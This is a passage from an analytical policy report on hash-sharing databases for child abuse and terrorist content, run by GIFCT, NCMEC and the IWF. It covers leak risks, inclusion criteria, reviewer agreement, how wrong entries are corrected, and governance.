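Cryptographers normally assume that an attacker will learn how a system works, so they rely on a secret key that its owner can replace. PhotoDNA has no such key. Once its design becomes public, the only remedy is to change the function and hash every original again, which GIFCT cannot do by itself.

A promise that hashes cannot be reversed is also hard to correct once people rely on it. Hawkes and colleagues wrote to NCMEC twice between August and December 2023 to say that their results contradicted the Take It Down help page. When they wrote their paper, they had received no reply and the page had not changed. They advise people to think carefully before reporting pictures that may never appear online, but make an exception for anyone with serious reason to expect publication. For a teenager facing blackmail, a blurred reconstruction from a stolen hash is surely a smaller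 danger than the release of the picture. Users could compare these dangers themselves if the page described the risk of reconstruction accurately.

### A few holders or every device

The harm from a leaky hash depends on who can obtain it. GIFCT restricts access to its database to member companies that have completed an information-sharing agreement and must follow a code of conduct. Its report for 2025 names 23 platforms that had connected to the database or were doing so, several of them under the same owner. A vetted company that tried to invert hashes would break its commitments and gain little, since it can already see the matching files on its own service. Theft and dishonest employees are the more serious risks. A British draft code, *Draft amendments to Illegal content Codes of Practice for search services*, expects services to secure their hash sets against unauthorised access and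 interference.

Every additional holder adds to the risk. If n organisations each have a probability q of leaking the list in a given year, and the leaks are independent, the chance of at least one leak is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

If q is 1%, the chance of at least one leak is about 5% with five holders and 18% with twenty, and a leak is practically certain with a thousand. A leak is also permanent, so a thief who can recover only outlines today can try again when methods improve.

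Putting the list on every phone would remove this protection. Governments have considered this approach, called client-side scanning, as a way to check messages before encryption. Deryck and colleagues say leakage matters most in this setting. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, who extracted NeuralHash from an iPhone, add that a function installed on people's own devices cannot stay secret.

Cryptography can hide the list even when the function is public. Hawkes and colleagues recommend private set intersection, a protocol that lets two parties find the entries their lists share without revealing the rest. Apple's abandoned plan for scanning photos included a version of it. Hawkes and colleagues' design for Take It Down would let a platform learn a reported hash only if it already stored the matching picture. They had not built it and knew of no existing protocol that suited a short list of reports,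 a platform with billions of files and a third party in between. Ordinary private set intersection also looks for identical entries, whereas perceptual matching needs to find close ones.

### Testing for leaks

Before sharing any detector, its owner can ask what an outsider would learn from the list, the algorithm, or both. The answers are fairly clear for hashes.

| What the outsider obtains | What the outsider learns |
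|---|---|
| The list alone | The number of entries and any labels stored with them, such as the terrorist group or type of content |
| The algorithm alone | How matching works and where it fails, but nothing about the listed items |
| Both | Whether any file they already have is on the list; with perceptual hashes, also the rough content of listed pictures |

The owner of a PDQ or PhotoDNA list should plan for the last row, because anyone who steals the list can find out how the hashes work. A fair test therefore gives the attacker the real algorithm and many pictures similar to the listed ones. It also defines success beforehand, such as whether a viewer can tell what a picture shows or recognise the person in it. For abuse images, only organisations that may lawfully hold the originals can make the final comparison. A classifier is harder to test this way because the model contains what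 it learned from its examples, so anyone who copies it gets something of both the list and the algorithm.

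## Deciding what goes on the list

Even when hashing works well, someone has to decide which files belong on the list. The IWF checks each image or video against criminal law. GIFCT's members come from many countries and have no shared legal definition of terrorism, so GIFCT wrote its own inclusion criteria, the rules for which items companies may add. It has widened them considerably since the database began.

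### How the IWF adds an entry

Images reach the IWF from the public, from children who report pictures of themselves, from its own analysts' searches, and from the Child Abuse Image Database (CAID), which holds material collected by British police. According to the IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards*, one of 14 assessors views each item and decides whether it is criminal under UK law. If it is, the assessor grades it by the most serious activity it shows, using the three categories in the sentencing guidelines for England and Wales. Category A covers penetrative activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal, B covers other sexual activity, and C covers all other indecent images.

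The assessor then adds metadata, such as the age and sex of each child and the type of activity. The IWF records less metadata for videos, partly to protect the assessors' wellbeing. Once the assessor has finished, software creates the hash. A five-person quality assurance team, which reports to a different director from the rest of the hotline, checks the assessments for accuracy and consistency.

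In 2025 the IWF assessed 514,831 images and videos of child sexual abuse. Of these, 317,101 were new and went onto the hash list, which had 3,224,085 entries at the end of the year. Staff reviewed the other 197,730 to check their quality or improve their metadata.

These figures leave out the items that assessors rejected. The IWF also assessed more than 600,000 images and videos from CAID in 2025. Many were not criminal, or the assessors could not be certain that they showed a child. If the 14 assessors did all the CAID work, each judged about 43,000 items that year, or roughly 200 per working day. That pace would be possible only if most of the decisions were fairly obvious.

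### NCMEC's lists and the edges of the law

Child-protection bodies vet the entries on NCMEC's lists, except for a separate industry list that relies on the judgement of the companies contributing to it. For the vetted lists, NCMEC's own analysts hash files from companies' reports, and the IWF and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection supply hashes of material they have reviewed. Companies adding hashes to the industry list classify each file by whether the child has reached puberty and whether the file shows a sexual act or a sexualised display of the body.

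National laws agree about images of young children being abused but differ on borderline material. British law prohibits "indecent" photographs of anyone under 18. US federal law has the same age limit but requires sexually explicit conduct, which can include a "lascivious exhibition" of the genitals but not nudity alone. Some Category C images could therefore be criminal in Britain but lawful in the United States. Britain also has a separate offence for drawings and cartoons, and the IWF's list includes 8,988 such items, less than 0.3% of the total. In the United States, a drawing generally has to be legally obscene to be criminal.

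The metadata helps companies handle these differences. The IWF says its entries are compatible with the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and with the Interpol Baseline, a standard for material that all 196 Interpol member countries prohibit. To fit every country's laws, the Baseline covers only images of real children who appear to be younger than about 13, and only those that show sexual activity or focus on the genital or anal area. A company that used only Baseline entries would have little reason to worry about national differences, but it would miss most abuse images of teenagers.

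Assessors also have difficulty with images of older teenagers, because nobody can reliably tell a 17-year-old from an 18-year-old by looking. The IWF must be certain that the person is under 18 before it asks a website to remove an image. Police records in CAID can establish the person's age by identifying the victim, and one identification may allow an analyst to have hundreds of web pages removed. Assessors also use these records for close-ups and obscured images that do not clearly show abuse on their own.

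Without such a record, the IWF used to class a doubtful image as lawful. In October 2025 it began grading some of these images as "exploitative". The new category includes sexualised pictures that fall just short of the criminal threshold, pictures of people who are probably but not certainly children, and lawful pictures of a child who also appears in abuse images. Assessors put more than 72,000 images into it in just over two months, including some they had previously judged lawful. The IWF has so far used the category internally but intends to share it with companies, which would extend hash sharing beyond criminal material.

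### GIFCT's criteria

Before the terrorist-content database existed, companies disagreed even about extreme propaganda. In 2015 the Islamic State released a video of its fighters burning a captured Jordanian pilot to death. Some large platforms rushed to remove it, while others left it up or allowed stills from it, citing free expression. The academics Daniel Byman and Chris Meserole recall this episode in *Broadening the GIFCT Hash-Sharing Database Taxonomy*, a collection of papers that GIFCT (2021) published, and argue that companies have to trust one another to apply the same criteria because a company that receives a hash cannot see the content it represents.

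The founding companies chose a narrow rule they could all accept. A company could add an image or video it had removed as terrorist content if the producer was on the UN Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. In practice, this meant mostly the Islamic State, al-Qaeda and the Taliban. The companies could use the UN's decisions about particular groups, so they did not have to agree on a definition of terrorism.

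On 15 March 2019, a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He did not belong to a listed group, so his video did not qualify for GIFCT's hash database. GIFCT created a separate category for it and, the following month, a standing procedure called the Content Incident Protocol. The protocol let companies share hashes of attack footage under four conditions: the attack was real, the attacker had recorded or livestreamed it, the footage showed murder or attempted murder, and it was spreading on members' platforms or so widely elsewhere that it seemed bound to reach them. GIFCT has since revised and renamed the procedure, which now requires a formal decision by GIFCT's board. According to GIFCT, the procedure had allowed members to share hashes from 13 attacks by the end of 2025.

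Companies could now share hashes of the Christchurch video but not of the gunman's manifesto, because the database did not accept PDFs. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later that year cited the manifesto as an inspiration. In 2021 GIFCT decided to accept attackers' manifestos, branded terrorist publications, and web addresses where Tech Against Terrorism, which alerts platforms to terrorist material, had found such content.

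GIFCT's *HSDB Taxonomy* (2022) contains the resulting rules. Material from UN-listed groups still qualifies, as does footage from attacks that activate the incident procedure. Other material has to meet four requirements:

- its producer is not a government body;
- it carries a logo, slogan or other sign of a violent group, movement or ideology;
- hatred of people for a characteristic such as race, religion or sex is central to that group or movement;
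- the content itself calls for violence.

GIFCT asked experts to choose particular manifestos and publications that met these tests, instead of leaving companies to apply the tests to every manifesto they came across. For a well-known document, experts could make the difficult judgement once, before anyone created a hash.

Companies also label hashes by the behaviour the content shows. GIFCT reports that about 91% of hashes had a behavioural label at the end of 2024. Of these, 75.94% were for glorifying terrorist acts, 16.65% for graphic violence, 5.27% for recruitment and instruction, and 2.14% for imminent threats. Glorification therefore accounted for about 69% of all hashes. The figures were almost the same a year later, when 92% of hashes had a behavioural label and 75.62% of those were for glorification. In both years, about 13% of hashes had a label for a particular attack, so some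 must have had both types of label.

These labels are older than the broader criteria. By 2021, companies were already using the same four for material from UN-listed groups. Later, content could also qualify because of what it contained, even if its producer was not on the UN list.

### The charge of bias

In its first year as an independent organisation, GIFCT commissioned an outside review of its effects on human rights. Allison-Hope, Andersen and Morgan (2021) consulted about 40 people and organisations, as well as GIFCT's member companies, for the review, *Human Rights Assessment*. They reported a widespread view that counterterrorism focused disproportionately on Islamist extremism and too little on white supremacist and Hindu nationalist violence. They wrote that GIFCT had not caused this bias but could perpetuate it by running a database that dealt mainly with Islamist groups.

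According to GIFCT, 93.3% of the hashed content in its database in July 2021 came from entities on the UN list, and the other 6.7% came from three attacks. Byman and Meserole describe the list as overwhelmingly skewed towards groups that call themselves Islamist, with few far-right or ethnonationalist groups. They attribute this to political priorities in how the UN and governments designate groups.

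The list can have this effect even if the UN is unbiased. GNET (2021), GIFCT's academic research network, pointed out that a group is put on the sanctions list only if its terrorist acts are serious enough to bring international condemnation and sanctions. A database built on the list leaves out violence that does not lead to sanctions and violence by people who belong to no organisation.

These figures alone can't establish whether the database over-represented Islamist material, because that depends on how much terrorist content of each kind was online. The Islamic State published more than the large platforms could remove, so even a politically neutral rule would have produced many Islamic State hashes. But the original rule clearly excluded the manifestos from the attacks in Norway in 2011 and in Christchurch and El Paso in 2019, although all of them inspired violence.

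GIFCT accepted the criticism. It had already announced a review of its criteria in February 2021, while the assessment was still under way (GIFCT, 2021). In its reply to the assessment, *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Preventing Terrorist and Violent Extremist Exploitation* (2021), GIFCT presented the broader criteria as a way to address bias and cover more kinds of terrorist content. In May 2026, it said in *Updates to Our Human Rights Policy* (2026) that it was preparing a report on what it had done since the assessment.

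The published figures do not show how much the balance has changed, because the behavioural labels do not record ideology. The attack labels provide some evidence, but it is incomplete. At the end of 2025, three far-right attacks, in Christchurch, Halle and Buffalo, accounted for 169,310 hashes, about 7% of the database. But hash counts can be misleading, since the database had about 2.4 million hashes for 408,000 distinct items. The killing of one man in Udaipur, India, accounted for 119,764 hashes, more than any other attack.

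One of the additions may have done little to correct the imbalance. Tech Against Terrorism's *TCAP Report* (2022) covers the web addresses the organisation collected in the year to November 2021. Its experts submitted 18,958 addresses with terrorist content, and the report counts 18,787 with Islamist content. Tech Against Terrorism also included far-right groups that governments had designated as terrorist, but their content evidently made up very little of what it found.

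Civil liberties groups worried instead that broader criteria would be vaguer. Allison-Hope and colleagues found that nearly everyone they consulted wanted GIFCT to define terrorist content by behaviour instead of by group, because group-based definitions had stigmatised Muslim communities and missed attackers who belonged to no group. They also warned that companies might end up removing journalism, political speech and evidence of human rights abuses. They considered Muslim users especially vulnerable to such removals, so adding more far-right material would not by itself protect them. They therefore advised GIFCT to make its definitions as narrow as possible.

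When GIFCT announced the expansion, Emma Llansó of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, said it made better transparency and accountability more urgent (Culliford, 2021). GIFCT's director at the time, Nicholas Rasmussen, acknowledged that going too far could violate people's right to free expression.

The rules GIFCT adopted are fairly cautious. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a London research organisation, had studied attacks in which no group played a clear role. Its 2022 paper, *A Taxonomy for the Classification of Post-Organisational Violent & Terrorist Content*, classifies material by purpose, such as inspiring violence, promoting an ideology or giving instructions, so it can cover content that belongs to no group. GIFCT still requires a recognisable sign of a violent group, movement or ideology, which gives reviewers something definite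 to look for. But a video that urges people to attack a minority without showing such a sign could fail GIFCT's test, even though many people would call it terrorist content.

### Whether reviewers agree without context

The IWF and GIFCT differ mainly in how far independent reviewers would agree about an item without knowing who posted it or why. Byman and Meserole think agreement is harder to reach on terrorist content than on CSAM, because one person may see propaganda where another sees a dissident's legitimate speech. Tech Against Terrorism's *Understanding Hash List Sizes* reports that the organisation has 213,512 hashes from an archive of 53,990 files, whereas CSAM databases often have millions. It attributes the difference partly to context, which often determines whether terrorist content breaks a platform's rules or the law. But it adds that work against other online harms has had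 decades of legal development and investment, so the size of a list is weak evidence of how much reviewers agree.

Agreement can be measured directly. Two trained reviewers look at the same files separately, without captions or account details, and decide which ones to list. The percentage of matching decisions can be misleading, because most files are usually ineligible and the reviewers will agree on many of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic for this purpose, corrects for chance agreement:

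κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of matching decisions and pₑ is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two companies review the same 1,000 files, each lists 100 of them, and they make the same decision on 900. They agree 90% of the time, but chance would give 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%, so kappa is only 0.44. Their lists have only 50 files in common, and each company would reject half of the other's list. If they agreed on 980 files instead, kappa would be 0.89 and each would accept 90 of the other's 100 entries. Companies with that level of agreement could mostly trust a shared list, while those in the first case would have to recheck every match.

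GIFCT's closest published equivalent is feedback from members, who can say whether they agree with a hash's labels and whether the content belongs in the database. According to GIFCT, members agree in most of this feedback, but only about 2% of hashes had any at the end of 2025. Members choose which hashes to comment on and can see the labels beforehand, so their agreement is not independent. GIFCT also tries to limit disagreement in advance by basing its thresholds on areas of broad consensus among members, according to its website.

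The level of agreement affects how companies use each list. A company can block matches to the IWF's list based on the assessor's decision, whereas GIFCT's members still have to judge each match themselves. Large companies told Allison-Hope and colleagues that they treated the database mainly as a source of tips. Sharing therefore saves them some of the work of finding terrorist content, but much less of the work of judging it.

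Reviewers of CSAM sometimes need context too, as the IWF's use of police records shows. But the missing fact is usually the person's age, which is the same in every copy of the picture, so the IWF can list the hash once the police have established it. With terrorist content, the missing fact is often the purpose of a particular upload, which a hash entry cannot record. GIFCT staff in the 2021 collection give the example of a terrorist group's logo, which may appear in propaganda or on a professor's lecture slides.

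| Item | What a reviewer needs to know | Whether the answer holds for every copy |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse image of a young child | Usually nothing beyond the image | Yes |
| Sexual image of a 17-year-old | The person's age | Yes |
| Video by a UN-listed group, or an attacker's own footage | Who made it | Yes for its origin, but some copies may be news or research |
| Post praising an attack | What the author meant and who is posting it | Often not |

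GIFCT's original rule and its rule for attackers' footage both depend mainly on who made the item, which reviewers can often establish from a logo or from reports of the attack. Glorification, the label on the largest group of hashes in the database, takes more interpretation. In 2021, GIFCT's definition covered content that "glorifies, praises, condones, or celebrates" an attack, and independent reviewers may well disagree about whether a speaker is condoning violence or explaining it.

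Instructions can be even harder to judge. When GIFCT considered behavioural criteria in 2021, member companies pointed out that bomb-making instructions also appear lawfully in forums about hunting, military training and fireworks. Two reviewers could agree about what such a text teaches and still disagree about whether it belongs on a terrorist-content list.

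## Running the database and correcting wrong entries

Once a company decides that a file meets GIFCT's criteria, other companies can use that decision without seeing the file, and they may repeat the first company's mistakes. GIFCT publishes a fair amount about how the database grows, but much less about how often its entries are wrong.

### From one company to the next

Suppose a video service finds a clip in which a UN-listed group celebrates an attack. The service computes one or more hashes of the clip, checks that the clip meets the inclusion criteria and, as GIFCT explains, adds the hashes to the database with labels.

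Later, someone uploads the same clip to a file-storage company that also uses the database. The company's software hashes the upload and looks for a match. In the procedure GIFCT describes, matching uploads go to a human reviewer, who can see the upload and the entry's labels but not the video service's copy. After deciding what to do, the reviewer can leave feedback on the entry, though Thorley describes this step as optional.

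The second company doesn't have to do any of this. A case study of the text-sharing site JustPaste.it, which GIFCT published with Tech Against Terrorism, explains that members don't have to agree on content policies, report a match to anyone or act on it. The Counter Extremism Project's *GIFCT Webinar Reveals Little About Use of Hashing Database*, a critical commentary by an advocacy group, calls this disturbing. But this freedom also protects users from wrong entries, because a reviewer who sees that the matched content is a news report can leave it online. It also means that GIFCT can't calculate an error rate from matches that companies never report.

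Allison-Hope and colleagues recommended in 2021 that GIFCT work with outside groups on ways to measure how companies use the database. GIFCT (2022) postponed discussion of this until the following year. Its annual reports for 2024 and 2025 still give the number of hashes in the database but not the number of matches.

### More hashes, but not more services

The following figures come from those two reports. GIFCT published the second in May 2026. All the figures are approximate except the numbers of services and members.

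| | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | 2.3 million | 2.4 million |
| Distinct items | 408,000 | 408,000 |
| of which images | 330,000 | 329,000 |
| of which videos | 78,000 | 79,000 |
| of which texts from PDFs | 200 | 200 |
| Hashes with feedback | 2% | 2% |
| Services using or joining the database | 24 | 23 |
| GIFCT members | 33 | 39 |

The database gained about 123,500 hashes in 2025, but the number of distinct items hardly changed. Most of the new hashes probably came from altered copies of known items, or from the same items hashed in another format. Some could also have come from new items that deletions offset in the count. GIFCT gives 123,500 as both the number of hashes members added and the net increase, and both can be right only if members deleted almost nothing. GIFCT reported that the total fell slightly in 2024 because members had reviewed their submissions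 and deleted hashes they no longer needed.

Seven companies joined GIFCT in 2025, including TikTok, Roblox, Snap and the AI developer Anthropic. None of them appears on GIFCT's list of services using or joining the database. Members also receive research, advice and alerts about attacks, so a company can have good reasons to join without matching hashes. The number of services on the list fell by one because X, formerly Twitter, left GIFCT.

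The companies that join may not be the ones with the most terrorist content. GIFCT's *Independent Advisory Committee Annual Report 2024 and Forward Plan for 2025* (2025) notes that many new members are subsidiaries of other companies and that there is little evidence of terrorist content on the new members' platforms. The committee accepts that many riskier platforms may not want to join.

Matching also misses some material on services that use it. In August 2026 GIFCT described a report, produced with the UK Home Office, which found terrorist material still available on file-sharing services despite hash matching and other controls. People often post links to these files on other sites, where the file-sharing company has difficulty monitoring them.

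### Sharing after an attack

A hash ordinarily enters the database after a company happens to find an item. When an attack occurs, GIFCT can instead activate its incident response, which alerts members and, in some cases, lets them share hashes of the attacker's footage. GIFCT counted seven activations in 2024 and 14 in 2025.

Activations doubled from 2024 to 2025, but the number that opened the database to new footage fell from four to two. The four in 2024 followed a school shooting in Perry, Iowa, a killing in Levittown, Pennsylvania, a series of stabbings in Eskişehir, Turkey, and a hostage-taking in Volgograd, Russia. The two in 2025 followed stabbings in Pirkkala, Finland, and Odintsovo, near Moscow. In the other 12 activations that year, GIFCT gave members information and support but no new category of hashes.

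Part of the increase probably comes from broader rules. In September 2025 GIFCT introduced three new types of activation. A Perpetrator Content Incident covers footage made by the attacker and is the only type that allows members to share hashes of that footage. A Digital Footprint Incident is for an attacker who was very active online but did not record the attack. An Incident Advisory is for events that are still unclear or have no obvious end. GIFCT activated its response six times in the first eight months of 2025 and eight times in the last four, and six of those eight activations were Incident Advisories.

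An increase in attacks with an online side may also have contributed, but the activation figures are not enough to separate its effect from that of the change in rules. GIFCT and its members exchanged information about 113 violent incidents in 2025 and activated the response for about one in eight. The starting point is also uncertain, because the 2025 report lists only five activations for 2024, leaving out two, in Mumbai and Aleppo, that were in the previous year's report.

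Attacks differ widely in how many hashes they produce. By the end of 2025 the database had 6,652 hashes for Odintsovo, two weeks after that activation, but 99 for Pirkkala and three for a 2023 bank shooting in Louisville, Kentucky. These figures depend on how many versions people circulated and companies hashed, so they are a poor measure of how serious an attack was. GIFCT attributes the new hashes in 2024 to repeated attempts to share footage altered to escape detection. Companies have to respond quickly to such attempts, and someone hashing copies in a hurry could easily include a news broadcast that contains a few seconds of the original.

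### Why a wrong entry can stay for years

Members still rarely give feedback, although GIFCT (2024) described workshops in 2023 to encourage them to do so. For most entries, the database therefore records only the submitter's judgement. Reviewers at other companies may have looked at many more matches without recording an opinion.

Feedback alone does not remove an entry. GIFCT describes removal as a choice for member companies, which may review their own submissions from time to time, respond to another member's feedback, or reconsider an item because terrorist groups have started using it differently. When a reviewer at one company finds a mistake in another company's entry, the reviewer usually has to report it, and the company that submitted the hash has to agree and act.

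Correcting a wrong entry may also take more than one deletion. GIFCT's database has about six hashes for each distinct item, so removing one wrong hash can leave several others that match the same lawful picture. GIFCT can count distinct items, so it evidently has some way of grouping their hashes. It could use that grouping to show a reviewer's objection on every hash of an item, although its published descriptions cover feedback only on individual hashes.

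Someone correcting an entry also needs to know where it came from. According to NCMEC's technical documentation for its hash-sharing service, each entry has an identifier specific to the member that submitted it. A company with a complaint therefore knows where to send it. But if two members have submitted the same picture, one could withdraw its entry while the other's stays in place.

Entries are hardest to correct when the original file no longer exists. Each company keeps removed content for a limited period, partly because of privacy law, and then deletes it. GIFCT mentions the loss of the file as one reason a company may remove a hash, but the company can also leave the hash in the database, even though nobody can compare it with the original anymore.

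When a later upload matches an entry, reviewers can examine the upload, but it may not show whether the entry is wrong. If the hashes are cryptographic, a reviewer can judge the entry by judging the upload. Perceptual hashes can produce false matches, so a reviewer who sees a harmless holiday photograph cannot tell whether the entry is wrong or only the match is. Deleting the hash would prevent another mistake of this kind, but it might also allow genuine propaganda back onto several services.

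Checking all 408,000 items in GIFCT's database from scratch, at one minute each, would take 6,800 hours, or about four years of full-time work for one person, and many of the videos would take longer. In 2024 GIFCT spent $183,753 on the database and incident response together, not counting member support and general administration. It could much more easily afford to check a sample, or the entries that produce the most matches.

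### The Colombian police cartoon

The clearest example of what a single wrong entry can do comes from Meta. In September 2020, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and depicted police violence. Meta had added the cartoon to one of its Media Matching Service banks, which are collections of known images that its software can remove automatically. The software matched the post, and Meta removed it. The case later reached the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions.

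The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) reports that 215 users appealed against removals of the cartoon and that 98% of the appeals succeeded. Despite these decisions, Meta kept the cartoon in the bank, where it could cause more removals. It was only after the Board selected one user's case that Meta concluded that the post broke no rule. Meta then restored that post and other copies that the bank had wrongly removed.

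The 98% covers only one picture and the users who appealed, so it is not an error rate for Meta's banks. The number of removals is at least 215, because some users presumably never appealed. The 98% does show that Meta's reviewers could easily recognise the mistake. They did so repeatedly, but their decisions did not lead anyone to remove the picture from the bank.

A simple calculation shows how much this missing connection matters. Let a be the share of wrongful removals that users appeal, s the share of those appeals that succeed, f the chance that a successful appeal leads someone to question the entry, and d the chance that the company then deletes it. If these chances are the same for every removal, the expected number of wrongful removals before the company corrects the entry, including the one that prompts the correction, is

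1 / (a × s × f × d).

Suppose users appeal 10% of removals and 90% of appeals succeed. Only one successful appeal in ten leads anyone to question the entry, and the company deletes half of the entries it questions. The formula then gives about 222 wrongful removals. If every successful appeal automatically sent the entry for review, the figure would fall to about 22, even if reviewers judged no better and users appealed no more often.

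The Board wanted Meta to limit the time between flagging an entry for another review and removing it, if the review finds that it breaks no rule. Meta's response, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, describes early tests of a "hygiene sweep" that uses appeals to find patterns in mistaken matches. Some teams could already flag such entries for another review, and others were developing the ability to do so.

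This case does not provide an error rate for GIFCT's database. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2022) told the Board that the bank was probably Meta's own and that the cartoon probably did not qualify for GIFCT's database. It also said outsiders could not tell whether Meta kept GIFCT's hashes in the same bank. A wrong entry in the shared database might do less damage per match, because GIFCT's members often review matches before acting, but it might also be harder to correct. Meta had the picture, received the appeals and controlled the bank, but a GIFCT member that receives an appeal may have no power over the entry that caused it.

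### Auditing a whole list

An audit can find wrong entries before anyone complains, if the auditors can see the original files. NCMEC has the original files for its own list, and in 2023 it had an outside company, Concentrix, check whether listed images and videos were CSAM under US federal law. NCMEC reported that the auditors confirmed 99.99% of those they reviewed. If the rest of the list is equally accurate, it has about 100 wrong entries per million.

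A list with very few wrong entries can still produce many wrong matches, because some entries match far more often than others. In a list of 10,000 entries, 9,999 might be correct and produce ten matches a month each, while the other is a popular lawful picture that produces 50,000. An audit would rate the list 99.99% accurate, although a third of its matches would involve the wrong entry. This is less likely with abuse images, which few people mistake for anything lawful, than with political material. A cartoon about the police may spread widely because it is lawful and people agree with it. Auditors can allow for this by checking the entries with the most matches as well as a random sample.

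The random sample has to be fairly large if wrong entries are rare. If auditors check n randomly chosen entries and find none wrong, they can be 95% confident that the share of wrong entries is below about

3 / n.

Reviewers would have to check 30,000 entries without finding a mistake to conclude that fewer than one in 10,000 is wrong. If they checked 300 and found none, they could conclude only that fewer than one in 100 is wrong.

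GIFCT first reviewed a sample of hashes in 2022, after taking over management of the database from Meta (GIFCT, 2022). Its reports for 2024 and 2025 do not include an error rate. Missing files would complicate any attempt to calculate one. Suppose auditors sampled 3,000 hashes, found that companies still had the files for 1,800 and judged all of those correct. They could be confident that less than 0.17% of the checkable entries were wrong, but they would not know the error rate for the other 40% of the database, which would probably include many of the oldest entries.

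### Lost evidence of war crimes

Automated removal can also destroy evidence, even when the software identifies a file correctly. People who film bombings or executions often have no safer place to keep the recordings than a social network, and investigators may not look for the footage until years later. Human Rights Watch reported in 2020 that about 11% of the social media posts it had cited in its reports as evidence of abuses were no longer online. It usually could not establish why a post had disappeared, so the figure covers more than automated removal.

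The best-known losses involved classifiers. In 2017 YouTube began using machine-learning software to find extremist videos, and thousands of videos documenting the war in Syria disappeared. Syrian Archive, a group that preserves such recordings, helped get many of them restored. A classifier can make this mistake with a video nobody has seen before, because an activist's recording of an attack may look much like a militant group's.

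Hash matching is a greater danger to recordings made by perpetrators than to new eyewitness videos, which it would not remove unless they resembled something already in the database. A terrorist group's film of an execution may clearly meet GIFCT's criteria and also be the best evidence of who carried out the killing. Every copy has a similar hash, including an archivist's, so if companies remove all matches automatically, a correct entry can erase evidence from several services at once. Human review helps only if the reviewer recognises why someone has uploaded the copy and the company's policies allow an exception.

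Allison-Hope and colleagues included a chapter on removing and preserving content in their assessment. They recommended that GIFCT bring governments, companies and others together to discuss legal exceptions for material that may serve as evidence. In its report for 2022, GIFCT listed this work as continuing and pointed to a working group's paper on privacy, data protection and access to data.

Keeping removed files in a secure archive would help investigators and let companies recheck old hashes. But it would also mean holding violent and personal material, possibly for longer than privacy law permits, and GIFCT's members would have to decide who could see it. A company could instead send likely evidence to an authorised archive before deleting its own copy. That archive might be able to check a disputed hash without giving the file to every company that uses the database.

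### The 2024 review

In 2024 GIFCT asked researchers from START, a terrorism research consortium based at the University of Maryland, to lead a review of the database. They held several sessions with member companies and with experts from six government and civil society organisations. The *Hash-Sharing Database Review* covers how members use the database, how well it works and what its inclusion criteria should be. Its recommendations aim to make the database more transparent and accurate. According to GIFCT, the researchers found barriers to giving feedback, which GIFCT was working to address.

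GIFCT (2025) promised to implement recommendations from the review during that year. In the published results, behavioural labels became only slightly more common, and feedback stayed as rare as before. GIFCT also stated in its report for 2025 that its staff can create hashes and that it has access to the database. The previous year's description included neither point. A central team with this access could help correct wrong entries, but GIFCT has not said that it can overrule the company that submitted an entry.

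A parallel review of incident response had more visible results. GIFCT rewrote the framework, published definitions of the new types of activation and practised using them with members. GIFCT's *Our Impact in 2025* (2026) describes these changes but does not name a specific change to the hash database. GIFCT may still have improved the database in response to the START review in ways that only members can see.

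Other work since then has focused on sharing more kinds of information. GIFCT's *Investigators Community of Practice Outputs Support Member T&S Efforts* describes a new non-disclosure agreement intended to prepare for tools that would complement hash sharing. For 2026, GIFCT announced a Signals Community of Practice, whose planned subjects include audio, web addresses and the paths users take between services. Thorley had already identified audio as a gap in 2023. GIFCT also wants the group to look for ways to refine the database, but it has not set a public target for feedback or a deadline for resolving disputed entries.

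## Deciding who controls the database and what it may be used for

When one GIFCT member disputes another's entry, the outcome depends on the companies, because they run the database as well as use it. NCMEC and the IWF are more independent of the companies whose files they help to check, although those companies help fund both organizations.

### Three kinds of control

NCMEC is a private body, but Congress gave it the job of receiving companies' reports. Federal law also lets its staff handle images that are illegal for almost anyone else to keep. Federal grants pay for much of this work, and private donors, including technology companies, also contribute. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) cites a New York Times investigation that found NCMEC's ties to Silicon Valley close enough to raise questions about its governance.

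The IWF has no comparable statute behind it. Its analysts can view criminal images because British police and prosecutors have agreed not to treat this work as an offence. Companies pay most of its costs through membership fees, but most of its trustees come from outside the industry. In 2013 Ken Macdonald, a former chief prosecutor for England and Wales, audited its effect on human rights. Douek notes that Macdonald found its appeals process and the independence of its inspections "insufficiently robust". A retired High Court judge later led the inspections.

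One of the IWF's mistakes shows why appeals matter. In 2008 it listed the cover of a 1976 album by the rock band Scorpions, which shows a naked girl. Internet providers then blocked the band's Wikipedia entry in a way that stopped most British users from editing any page on the site. The IWF withdrew the listing within days. It acted that quickly because thousands of people noticed the block and knew whom to blame. But someone whose upload disappears after a hash match may never learn that a list was involved.

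| | NCMEC | IWF | GIFCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Federal grants and donations | Members' fees | Board companies and members' dues |
| Who governs | A private board | Trustees, mostly from outside the industry | A board of member companies |
| Basis for its role | Federal statute | Criminal law and an agreement with police and prosecutors | An agreement among companies |
| Outside check | Courts and a commissioned audit | Inspections and appeals | Advisers whose advice the board may reject |

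### GIFCT's board and its advisers

Three of GIFCT's four founding companies, Meta, Microsoft and YouTube, have permanent seats on its Operating Board. The fourth, X, has left. According to GIFCT's *Governance*, the other members elect up to two more companies each year, and they chose Discord and Twitch for 2026. In November 2026, GIFCT (2026) described opening another elected seat as a priority for the year. The founders, who held every seat until recently, would then hold three of six.

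The board supplies GIFCT's operating budget. In 2025 GIFCT also made membership dues compulsory, which could eventually make it less dependent on its founders. New Public's *The terrorism database big platforms rely on* questions whether an organisation funded by its members and governed by its founders' employees has the power or the incentive to challenge them. Dues from more companies would spread influence more widely, but only among companies that GIFCT might need to criticise.

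GIFCT's *Membership* lists six conditions a company must meet to join. The company must publicly prohibit terrorist or violent extremist activity, accept users' reports and appeals, publish regular transparency reports, commit to the UN's principles on business and human rights, support civil society groups that challenge extremism, and show an interest in new technical tools. Because the last condition requires only an interest, a company can join without ever matching a hash.

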